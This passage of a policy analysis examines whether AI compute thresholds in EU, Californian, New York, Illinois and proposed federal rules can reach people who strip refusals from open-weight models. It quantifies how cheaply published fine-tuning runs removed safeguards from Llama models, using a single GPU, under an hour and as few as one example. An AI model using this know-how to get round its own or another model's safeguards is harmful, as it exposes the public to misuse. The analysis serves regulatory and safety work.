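The guidelines effectively leave the original provider responsible for smaller changes to an open-weight model. The Commission shifts the systemic-risk duties to those who make large changes on the grounds that the original provider cannot foresee what they will do. But safety removal is easy to foresee, since it has followed the release of almost every popular open-weight model, so a provider with systemic-risk duties would find it hard to justify a risk assessment that assumed the refusals would stay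 in place.

### California, New York and Illinois

The 10^26-operation threshold in American law goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which CSIS describes as the reference point for most state bills. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California came first, in September 2025, with *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025). It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Without this clause, a company could split its training into stages and claim that none of them passed the threshold.

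The law places duties on a frontier developer, which it defines separately as a person who has trained, or started training, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, and someone else removes its refusals by fine-tuning it on one graphics card. The altered model is still a frontier model because its compute total includes the original run. But the person who altered it used only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, so they are not a frontier developer and have no duties under the law.

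Together, the two definitions can also leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and another adds 3×10^25, the total is 1.1×10^26, which is above the threshold. But neither company has used 10^26 operations itself, so on the plain wording neither has any obligations.

Frontier developers must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. They also must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments in each model's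 report.

The original developer's duties do have some bearing on modifications by outsiders. Under SB 53, deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing a model's weights counts as deployment. A large developer must therefore report its assessment of catastrophic risk by the time it releases the weights. The developer must also report an incident in which "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights leads to death or injury. It is unclear whether removing the refusals from a freely downloadable model would be unauthorized, though this would probably depend on the model's licence.

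New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further in one respect. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the first version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, as well as any model made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a stronger one. According to CSIS, the distillation clause applied from $5 million of compute and probably arose from concern about DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025.

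That clause was a rare attempt to regulate a model because of its origin, even if training it took little compute. It would not have covered safety removal, which alters an existing model instead of training a new one to imitate it. New York's legislators dropped both the clause and the cost test in an amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines frontier models and frontier developers almost word for word as California does. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It exempts New York's universities when they do academic research on AI.

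Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law also takes effect in January 2027, though Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the main duties start in 2028. They include a yearly independent audit, which the other two states do not require.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same 10^26 threshold and fine-tuning clause, but defines a frontier developer slightly more loosely, as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. Those specifications include the original training run, so the state could try to argue that a person who fine-tunes a 10^26 model has trained a frontier model with enough compute, even though somebody else paid for nearly all of it. The more natural reading is the same as for California's law.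 The basic duties, such as publishing a report on each new model's intended uses and supported languages, are also plainly meant for companies that release models as products.

California may revise its thresholds. The California Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider how easily developers can tell in advance whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify that. The legislature also wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary.

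### California's vetoed bill of 2024

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) dealt with modified models in more detail than any of the laws now in force. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Some summaries, including the one by CSIS, incorrectly give the fine-tuning threshold as 10^25 operations.

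SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations was 30% of its main threshold, close to the EU's one third. But SB 1047 used a fixed number, while the EU uses a share of the original model's compute. A company fine-tuning a model trained with 6×10^26 operations would have crossed SB 1047's threshold at 5% of the original compute.

The bill's cost tests would have reduced the number of models it covered. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a developer would have needed about 1.4×10^26 operations to reach $100 million. For fine-tuning, the compute test was stricter, because 3×10^25 operations cost about $21 million at the same prices, which was already above the cost minimum. As chips became cheaper, the cost tests would have excluded larger and larger training runs.

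SB 1047 was also the only one of these measures to mention removing safeguards, defining "post-training modification" to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior of the model". It would have required the original developer's safety plan to explain in detail how its tests assessed the risks from such modifications. It would also have barred the developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a version derived from it, would cause mass casualties or comparable harm. A person who removed the refusals would have counted as a developer only if they met both fine-tuning tests.

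The bill's definition of derived versions included copies altered by methods other than fine-tuning, with no minimum cost. It also included copies fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 operations but, read literally, only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. It would therefore have covered a copy whose weights were edited directly, without further training, but might not have covered a copy fine-tuned for $2.50. A court might have read the clause more sensibly, and the original developer would still have had to test for the risks of fine-tuning.

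SB 1047 also set a threshold for hardware, defining a computing cluster as networked machines with a maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. CSIS notes that cluster operators would have had to check who their customers were. A cluster that fast would need about 320,000 A100 chips running at their rated speed. The published efforts to remove safeguards from open-weight models used between one and eight chips.

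In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He was writing about small models in general, but the objection applies equally to small modifications of large ones. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped the rules on derived models.

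### The federal bills of 2026

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but members of Congress have proposed several. Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements vary with the developer's size and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original sponsors, has since proposed a revised version.

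Two more proposals appeared in the week before 4 December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democratic representatives and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the states' 10^26 definitions would remain in force.

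The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, set limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, so the government could use a FLOP count to cap training as well as to decide whom to regulate. Hashim and colleagues consider this draft the strongest of the three, but point out that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect.

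All three proposals focus on what a developer does before it releases or uses a model. A person who downloads an open-weight model and alters it has no release to submit for approval and no staff for an evaluator to join. Congress could extend any of the proposals to altered copies by defining "frontier model" to include them, but enforcing such a rule would require finding the person responsible. The bills would probably affect safety removal mainly when the regulator decides whether a developer can publish the weights.

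Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, circulated its own draft bill in Congress in October 2026. The draft set the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that the draft would override some state laws and that Anthropic had promised to rewrite that part.

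### 10^25 or 10^26?

David Sacks, a technology investor who has served as the White House's adviser on AI, criticized Anthropic's number in a post on X, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He accepted that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but argued that the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups.

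Compute prices support his view of the trend. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run cost about $7 million in 2024, which a well-funded startup could already afford. Because the cost of a given amount of compute tends to fall, any fixed threshold will cover more companies each year unless somebody raises it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, the definitions in California, New York and Illinois do not cover most of a leading developer's recent models. Outside estimates are consistent with his account. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. The list is incomplete because companies rarely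 publish their training compute, but it suggests that a 10^25 threshold would cover most frontier models, while a 10^26 threshold excludes many of them.

The two arguments are compatible, because a single threshold has to both identify capable models and leave small companies alone. The states already separate these goals to some extent by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. A 10^25 threshold with a similar revenue test would meet much of Sacks's objection.

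The choice between the two thresholds affects safety removal only indirectly. A lower threshold would bring more original developers under the law, including more who publish their weights, and they would have to consider what happens after release. It would not cover people who modify the models, because they use far less compute than either threshold.

### The rules compared

The table leaves out the federal proposals, whose terms may still change. In the last column, "modifier" means someone who removes the refusals from a model another company developed.

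| Rule | Threshold and what it triggers | Whose compute counts | Could it reach a modifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | the compute used to train the model | only through the one-third rule |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP: notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | the model's cumulative training compute | only through the one-third rule |
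| EU, modified models | more than a third of the original compute; if unknown, 3.3×10^24 or 3.3×10^22 FLOP: modifier becomes a provider | the modifier's own | yes in principle, if the modifier supplies the model commercially; below a third, only on a broad reading of "significant change" |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations: transparency reports and incident reports; risk-management plan above $500 million in revenue | the developer's own, including later fine-tuning | no, unless the modifier uses 10^26 operations |
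| New York, RAISE Act as amended | same as California | same as California | no, unless the modifier uses 10^26 operations |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | same as California, plus yearly audits above $500 million in revenue | probably the developer's own, though the wording is looser | probably not |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million; for fine-tuned models, 3×10^25 and $10 million: safety plan, testing, audits | the original developer's, or the modifier's own for fine-tuning | only above both fine-tuning limits; the original developer had to plan for safety removal |

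## How many operations is that, and how far below the thresholds?

Volkov's 45-minute run on Llama 3 70B took at most 8.4×10^17 FLOP. The lowest threshold in any of the compute rules, the EU's fallback of 3.3×10^22 FLOP for modified models, is about 40,000 times larger. The 10^26 threshold in the American state laws is about 120 million times larger.

The European Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the chips and their running time, and the other uses the size of the model and the amount of text. A company may use any method that, in its best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30%.

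### Counting from the hardware

The hardware formula is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, or the share of that peak the chips reach. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Volkov used one A100, which has a peak speed of 3.12×10^14 FLOP/s, for 2,700 seconds. He does not report the utilisation, but setting it to 100% gives a ceiling of 8.4×10^17 FLOP. The five-minute run on the 8-billion-parameter model comes to at most 9.4×10^16 FLOP, and the fastest method, which took one minute on that model, to at most 1.9×10^16.

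The true figures are probably about half as large. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the research group calculates the compute of published models, puts typical utilisation at 30–50% for large runs spread over many chips, which lose time waiting for memory and for each other. A single chip avoids some of that waiting. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which would make Volkov's 70-billion-parameter run about 4.2×10^17 FLOP. That run took three quarters of an A100-hour, while an image generator in one of the Commission's examples took 200,000 A100-hours to train, or about 10^23 FLOP.

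The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, so storing the model's weights in 4 bits each, as Volkov did, does not lower the count. Epoch AI also makes no adjustment for precision.

### Counting from the model and the text

For most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Text processed twice counts twice toward D.

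Full fine-tuning takes three multiply-adds per parameter per token, and each multiply-add is two FLOP, which gives the 6. For Llama 3 70B, the total is 4.2×10^11 FLOP per token. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a guide for users of Google's JAX software, gives the same figure.

LoRA skips computing a correction for each original weight. That leaves two multiply-adds, or four FLOP, per parameter per token, plus a small amount for the adapter. For Llama 3 70B, this comes to about 2.8×10^11 FLOP per token.

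Both formulas leave out part of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the same text. Thinking Machines warns that this omission could matter for long texts. The omitted part adds little computation for short questions and answers.

### Do the two methods agree?

Volkov gives the number of training examples but not their length. Suppose he used the smaller of his two sets, with about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs of 300 tokens (roughly 225 words) each, and trained on it once. The model then processed 1.5 million tokens, and the text-based formula gives 4 × 70 billion × 1.5 million, or 4.2×10^17 FLOP. That matches the hardware estimate at 50% utilisation.

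The match depends on the assumed length, but other figures support it. At full speed, one A100 could process about 3 million tokens in 45 minutes, so the 5,000 pairs cannot have averaged more than about 600 tokens. At 30–50% utilisation, they would have averaged 180 to 300 tokens, an ordinary length for a question and a short answer.

Volkov also cites the speed at which Meta trained its first 65-billion-parameter Llama model, 380 tokens per second on each chip. At that speed, a chip processes about 1 million tokens in 45 minutes. LoRA needs less compute per token, and the model here is slightly larger. Adjusting for both gives about 1.4 million tokens, close to the assumed 1.5 million.

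The running times for the two model sizes also fit the formula, which predicts that the time to train on a fixed amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Llama 3 70B has 8.75 times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter version, and its run took nine times as long.

The Commission also wants providers of models with systemic risk to count the compute used to generate training examples that are not public, including the examples they throw away. If a model the size of Llama 3 70B had generated all 1.5 million tokens, this would add about 2.1×10^17 FLOP, bringing the total to 6.3×10^17, still under the hardware ceiling of 8.4×10^17. The comparisons below use the ceiling, so they probably understate the gap to the thresholds.

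### The distance to each threshold

A whole project might use more compute than one run on one chip. A more generous estimate assumes $200 of chip rental, roughly the full budget of the 2023 experiments on Llama 2. At $2 per GPU-hour, $200 buys 100 hours on an A100, or at most 1.1×10^20 FLOP. This is more than a hundred times the ceiling for the 45-minute run, but only about 1/300 of the lowest threshold.

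The last two columns of the table convert each threshold into chip time and money. They assume Nvidia's H100, a newer chip that the Commission rates at 989 trillion FLOP/s, running at 50% utilisation. The price is $2.95 an hour, the rate on 28 November 2026 in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Threshold | FLOP | Multiple of the 45-minute run | Multiple of $200 of A100 time | H100-hours to reach it | Rental cost |
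|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU fallback for modified models without systemic risk (a third of 10^23) | 3.3×10^22 | 40,000 | 300 | 19,000 | $55,000 |
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23 | 120,000 | 900 | 56,000 | $170,000 |
| EU one-third rule applied to Llama 3 70B | about 2.1×10^24 | 2.5 million | 19,000 | 1.2 million | $3.5 million |
| EU fallback for modified models with systemic risk (a third of 10^25) | 3.3×10^24 | 4 million | 30,000 | 1.9 million | $5.5 million |
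| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | 12 million | 90,000 | 5.6 million | $17 million |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | 120 million | 900,000 | 56 million | $170 million |

Rental prices depend on who measures them and how. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers paid an average of about $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Using the advertised price would raise the costs in the table by about a fifth.

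The choice of chip matters more for the $200 budget. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists October prices on one rental marketplace of $1.35 an hour for an A100 and $2.73 for an H100. The H100 is about three times as fast for twice the price, so $200 now buys up to 2.6×10^20 FLOP. That narrows the gap to the lowest threshold from 300 times to about 130 times.

The table's $17 million for 10^25 FLOP is more than double the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024. Much of the difference could come from utilisation, because the same calculation gives about $8 million if the hardware runs at full speed. Neither figure suggests that compute for large training runs has become cheaper to rent since 2024.

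A small company could reach the lowest threshold, 3.3×10^22 operations, by running one rented machine with eight H100s at 50% utilisation for about three months. No published experiment in removing refusals has needed close to that much compute.

### The one-third rule and the models' own training compute

The EU's fallback figures should not apply to Llama 3, because anyone can estimate its original training compute by both methods. Meta reports in its model card that it trained the models on more than 15 trillion tokens, using 6.4 million H100-hours for the 70-billion-parameter version and 1.3 million for the 8-billion-parameter one.

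The two formulas give different results, and for the larger model the results fall on either side of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The text-based formula gives 6.3×10^24 FLOP for the larger model and 7.2×10^23 for the smaller one. The hardware formula, with the Commission's H100 speed and 50% utilisation, gives 1.1×10^25 and 2.3×10^24.

The text-based figure is probably more accurate. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because a hardware estimate requires assuming a utilisation rate. If the text-based figures are right, Meta's chips averaged 28% of their peak speed on the larger model and 16% on the smaller one, which is below Epoch AI's usual range. Meta's total may include hours when the chips were idle or repeating lost work. But Meta used at least 15 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 70B would have passed 10^25 FLOP if it had used about 24 trillion.

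The disagreement between the two estimates hardly matters for safety removal. A third of the original compute is 2.1×10^24 FLOP on the text-based estimate and 3.8×10^24 FLOP on the hardware estimate. The 45-minute run was 2.5 million times below the lower figure and 4.5 million times below the higher one. The five-minute run on the 8-billion-parameter model was 2.6 million times below a third of the text-based estimate for that model.

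The two models give nearly the same ratio because the number of parameters cancels out. Let T be the number of tokens in the original training and M the number in the modification. A modifier using LoRA crosses the one-third line when

4 × P × M > ⅓ × 6 × P × T,

which simplifies to M > T/2. With full fine-tuning, the condition is M > T/3. So a person using LoRA has to process half as much text as the developer used to train the model in the first place, however large the model is. For Llama 3 that is 7.5 trillion tokens, or 25 billion question-and-answer pairs of 300 tokens each. One A100 working at the speed of Volkov's run would need more than 400 years.

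The same calculation works for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is clearly above the systemic-risk threshold. Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports that it was trained with 3.8×10^25 FLOP on 15.6 trillion tokens. A third of that compute is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. LoRA training on 1.5 million tokens would take about 2.4×10^18 FLOP, roughly 5 million times less. This ratio is twice the 2.5 million for Llama 3 70B only because this estimate uses the text-based count instead of the hardware ceiling.

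Adding the 45-minute run to the original total for Llama 3 70B increases it by about one part in 7.5 million. That is about 75,000 times less than the 1% of pre-training compute that Heim and Koessler gave as a typical figure for fine-tuning. Meta notes on its model card that others do not need to repeat the pre-training because the models are openly released. Someone removing the refusals therefore builds on 6.4 million GPU-hours of Meta's compute and uses less than one GPU-hour of their own.

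### How large an error would close the gap?

An error in utilisation cannot close the gap to the thresholds, because the ceiling already assumes the chip ran at full speed. Even if Volkov had used an H100 for the same 45 minutes, the ceiling would be 2.7×10^18 FLOP, about 12,000 times below the lowest threshold.

The published running times leave out failed attempts, which are a more realistic source of error. A hundred failures, each as long as the successful run, would bring the total to about 8.5×10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/400 of the lowest threshold. Reaching that threshold would take 40,000 runs of 45 minutes, or more than three years of continuous computation on one A100.

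Those failures might not count anyway. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research. A person who discards 99 badly tuned copies and keeps the hundredth could argue that only the last run produced the modified model.

Larger models need more compute for the same text. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, forty times as many as Llama 3 70B. If every parameter processed every token, LoRA training on 1.5 million tokens would take about 1.7×10^19 FLOP. The real figure is probably lower, because models of this size usually have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Epoch AI counts only these active parameters.

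The 3.3×10^22 fallback is unlikely to apply to a model that large. Training all 2.8 trillion parameters on the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 would take about 2.5×10^26 FLOP. Even if only one parameter in twenty were active, the total would be above 10^25, so the fallback for someone who altered the model would be 3.3×10^24. The LoRA run would use about 1/200,000 of that.

These pessimistic assumptions can also be combined. If someone used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, all of them active, and trained on Volkov's larger set of 18,000 pairs of 300 tokens each, a hundred runs would total about 9×10^21 FLOP, assuming all of them counted. That is more than 10,000 times the ceiling for Volkov's run, but still about 370 times below the 3.3×10^24 fallback.

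Epoch AI labels its compute estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", and expects the true value to lie within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively, with 90% probability. Even if the estimate for Volkov's run were too low by a factor of 31, the lowest threshold would still be about 1,300 times higher than the corrected figure. After the same correction, the compute that $200 buys on an A100 would still be about a tenth of that threshold.

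## Could a lower or differently counted threshold catch it?

Regulators could change a compute threshold so that it covered fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, but it would then cover almost every harmless modification too. It would still miss many of the altered models now in circulation, because the people who made them did no training.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, considered how a regulator might single out the few downstream modifiers who need regulating. They wanted a criterion that is a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, difficult to game and not too broad. Compute is fairly easy to measure. A regulator could lower the threshold, set it relative to the original model's compute, add the original compute to the modifier's own, or count training examples instead of operations, but each of these obvious changes does poorly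 on at least one of the other requirements.

### Lowering the number

Volkov's 45-minute run on Llama 3 70B used at most 8.4×10^17 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^17 would probably cover it. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, can do 10^17 FLOP in about 20 minutes at its rated speed of roughly 83 trillion FLOP/s. A rented A100 takes just over five minutes, which costs about 12 cents at October 2026 prices.

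Even a threshold of 10^17 FLOP would miss the smaller runs. Volkov's five-minute run on the 8-billion-parameter model stayed just below it, and training on 100 examples instead of 5,000 would use far less compute. If each of the 100 examples has 300 tokens and the model processes it once, LoRA training takes about 8.4×10^15 FLOP on the 70-billion-parameter model and just under 10^15 on the smaller one.

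Ordinary projects often use more compute. Stanford's Alpaca took 24 GPU-hours. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained small models to sort prompts into safe and unsafe, which is how some companies filter harmful requests. Their main experiment took about 110 training runs and 45 GPU-hours on rented RTX 4090s. The whole project, including pilots and follow-ups, cost $88.60.

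The table lists single training runs in order of compute. The rows for 100 examples are estimates based on the assumptions above. The figure for the safety classifier assumes that all 29,095 of its training prompts were the maximum 256 tokens long, although most were much shorter.

| Training run | FLOP | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, Llama 3 8B | about 10^15 | removing refusals |
| 100 examples, Llama 3 70B | about 8×10^15 | removing refusals |
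| Safety classifier with 400 million parameters | at most 1.8×10^16 | detecting harmful prompts |
| Volkov, Llama 3 8B, five minutes | at most 9.4×10^16 | removing refusals |
| Volkov, Llama 3 70B, 45 minutes | at most 8.4×10^17 | removing refusals |
| Alpaca, 24 GPU-hours at the speed of an A100 | at most 2.7×10^19 | following instructions |

No compute threshold separates harmful training runs from harmless ones. One low enough to cover refusal removal with 100 examples would also cover the training of a classifier that blocks harmful requests.

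### How many harmless models would a low threshold cover?

By a rough estimate, people publish about 100,000 fine-tuned models a year on Hugging Face, the largest public host of AI models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reported more than a million models there at the end of December 2024. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), published in August 2025, counted 1.86 million. These figures suggest that people were adding about a million models a year. The second paper also found about 191,000 links between a fine-tuned model and the model it came from, or about one for every ten models on the site.

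The best count of altered models comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs. It found 3,471 models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. About 89 appeared each month until October 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

Those rates correspond to about 1,100 and 4,100 models a year, or between 1% and 4% of the estimated 100,000. The higher figure overstates the share of fine-tuned models, because more than half of the recent altered models were made by editing the weights directly, without training, and because the number of ordinary fine-tuned models has probably grown since 2025. A reasonable guess is that 1% or 2% of published fine-tuned models have had their safeguards removed.

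Both parts of this estimate are uncertain. Laufer and colleagues could not count fine-tuned models whose makers did not name the original, and they counted adapters separately, so the true number of modified models is higher. 10a Labs found its candidates mainly through keyword searches and classified them with an AI model, without checking a sample by hand. In a separate search, described in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) identified 8,608 repositories of models with altered safeguards. 10a Labs' broadest count, which includes compressed copies and training data, is 12,360, so the two counts are at least of the same order of magnitude.

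If the estimate is right, a threshold low enough to cover all fine-tuning would cover 50 to 100 ordinary models for each one with its refusals removed. An agency that spent one hour on each of 100,000 notifications would need about 60 full-time officials. The real burden would be greater, because many people fine-tune models without publishing them. Alderete and colleagues, for example, trained about 110 models and kept none of the weights.

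Lighter duties would reduce the cost of covering so many people. Williams and colleagues suggest that simple registration could help regulators learn who modifies models and what risks they create. An online form might take a company a few minutes. But people who remove refusals to misuse a model have the least reason to register, so the register would mostly list other people.

Some people who want a model without refusals have legitimate uses for it. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and writing malware. The rest could have served good or bad purposes. A regulator who identified every case of safety removal would still have to work out which ones were cause for concern.

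### Setting the threshold relative to the original model

The EU's one-third rule sets a higher threshold for modifying a model that took more compute to train. To cover safety removal, the fraction would have to be extremely small. If Volkov used 1.5 million tokens, his run took about one fifteen-millionth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3 70B. Training on 100 examples would take about one 750-millionth. A rule set at one fifteen-millionth would also cover any LoRA project on Llama 3 with more than about 5,000 short examples, which includes much ordinary commercial work.

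A fixed fraction also allows the most compute for modifying the most capable models. One third of the original compute is about 2.4×10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B and 1.3×10^25 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, about 50 times as much. This makes sense for a regulator looking for large-scale retraining, but one concerned with safety removal would want the opposite, since removing the refusals from a larger model exposes more dangerous knowledge.

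### Building a stronger model in steps

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower fraction, 15%, to solve a different problem. A developer with a model just below a threshold may want a better one. Training it from scratch would exceed the threshold and create legal duties. The developer could instead continue training the old model, using an amount of compute that is itself below the threshold. The result might be as capable as a regulated model, although no single training run exceeded the threshold.

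They were writing mainly about President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, which did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its 10^26 threshold. They wanted to count this kind of disguised retraining but not ordinary fine-tuning, so they looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably makes a model better in general.

Their calculation uses a result from *Chinchilla*, a 2022 study by the AI company DeepMind of how a language model's prediction error falls as its training compute grows. In the version they use, the error is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is the compute. Repeated measurements of the error vary by about 1%, so they require a fall of 2% to be confident that an improvement is real. The error falls to 98% of its old value when the compute grows by a factor of

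0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4%. They round this up to 15%. Fine-tuning above that level, in one round or several, would count towards the threshold, and anything below it would not.

They argue that this rule would treat equally capable models alike and leave out individuals and small organisations. By their estimate, training a model with 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million, so fine-tuning it with 15% of that compute would cost about $15 million. Regulators would have few developers to watch, since at the end of 2024 fewer than ten worldwide seemed to have used more than 1.5×10^25 FLOP on a model.

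The proposal has some gaps even for its own purpose. A developer with a model at 9.5×10^25 FLOP could add 10^25, bringing the total to 1.05×10^26, and none of the addition would count because it is only 10.5% of the original. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that some methods greatly improve a model using 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute.

When a developer builds a stronger model in steps, adding up the compute helps a regulator judge the result, because the steps use a lot of compute and that compute makes the model stronger. Removing refusals adds almost no ability and almost no compute, so a regulator can't detect it from the total.

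A company that trains in steps avoids duties it would otherwise have, whereas someone who removes a model's refusals may be working on a model whose developer has already met every legal requirement, including notifying the regulator and carrying out the tests. The 15% rule exempts fine-tuning that creates no new general abilities, so it would exempt safety removal by design. For Llama 3 70B, the 15% line would be about 9.5×10^23 FLOP, or 1.1 million times the compute of Volkov's run.

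### Adding the original model's compute

A regulator could instead treat modifiers as if they had done the original training. Anyone who altered the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would then start well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. California's SB 53 counts compute in a similar way to define a frontier model, but not to determine who has duties.

This is the only one of the four changes that would reliably cover safety removal on a large model, because coverage would no longer depend on how many examples the modifier used. It would also cover a hospital that fine-tuned the model to summarise patient letters and a volunteer who improved the model's Welsh. Each would have the same duties as the company that built the model.

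Williams and colleagues point out that modifiers may not have enough information about the original model, or enough access to it, to find and reduce its risks. Faced with high costs, some small companies might leave the market, and others might ignore the rules if they thought enforcement was unlikely. Williams and colleagues conclude that the original model's compute is not a suitable measure on its own, because it does not reflect what the modifier changed or by how much.

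Pistillo and Villalobos reject counting all fine-tuning. Developers use it to align models with human preferences, so counting every operation would also burden people who make models safer. Like Heim and Koessler, they think fine-tuning is too cheap and common for regulators to track. Hugging Face had more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama in December 2024.

A smaller original model could still fall below the threshold. 10a Labs found that 41% of the entries in its collection had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and gaming graphics cards. A person who altered Llama 3 8B, for example, would be below 10^25 FLOP even after counting all the compute Meta used to train it. Lowering the threshold for inherited compute to 10^23 would cover people who alter that model, along with everyone who fine-tunes models of its size for harmless reasons.

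A regulator might accept this gap, since small models have less dangerous knowledge to expose, and an inherited threshold at 10^25 would then concentrate on the most serious cases. It would still place heavy duties on everyone who makes a harmless change to a large model, unless those duties also depended on whether the change had weakened the safeguards, which compute does not show.

### Counting examples instead of operations

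Examples are easier to count than operations. Williams and colleagues suggest a threshold based on the amount of data instead of compute, because modifiers may not be able to work out their compute accurately. They think the amount of data may also be a better guide to risk than the type of modification. But they list much the same weaknesses for a data threshold as for a compute threshold: it would miss small amounts of fine-tuning that remove safeguards, people could stop just short of it, and the exact number would be somewhat arbitrary.

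The published experiments support the first objection. Researchers have removed refusals with a single example, while Alderete and colleagues used 29,095 prompts to train a safety classifier. Any limit low enough to cover fine-tuning on 100 examples would cover nearly all fine-tuning. A limit based on the share of the original training text would be no better, because that share is almost the same as the share of the original compute.

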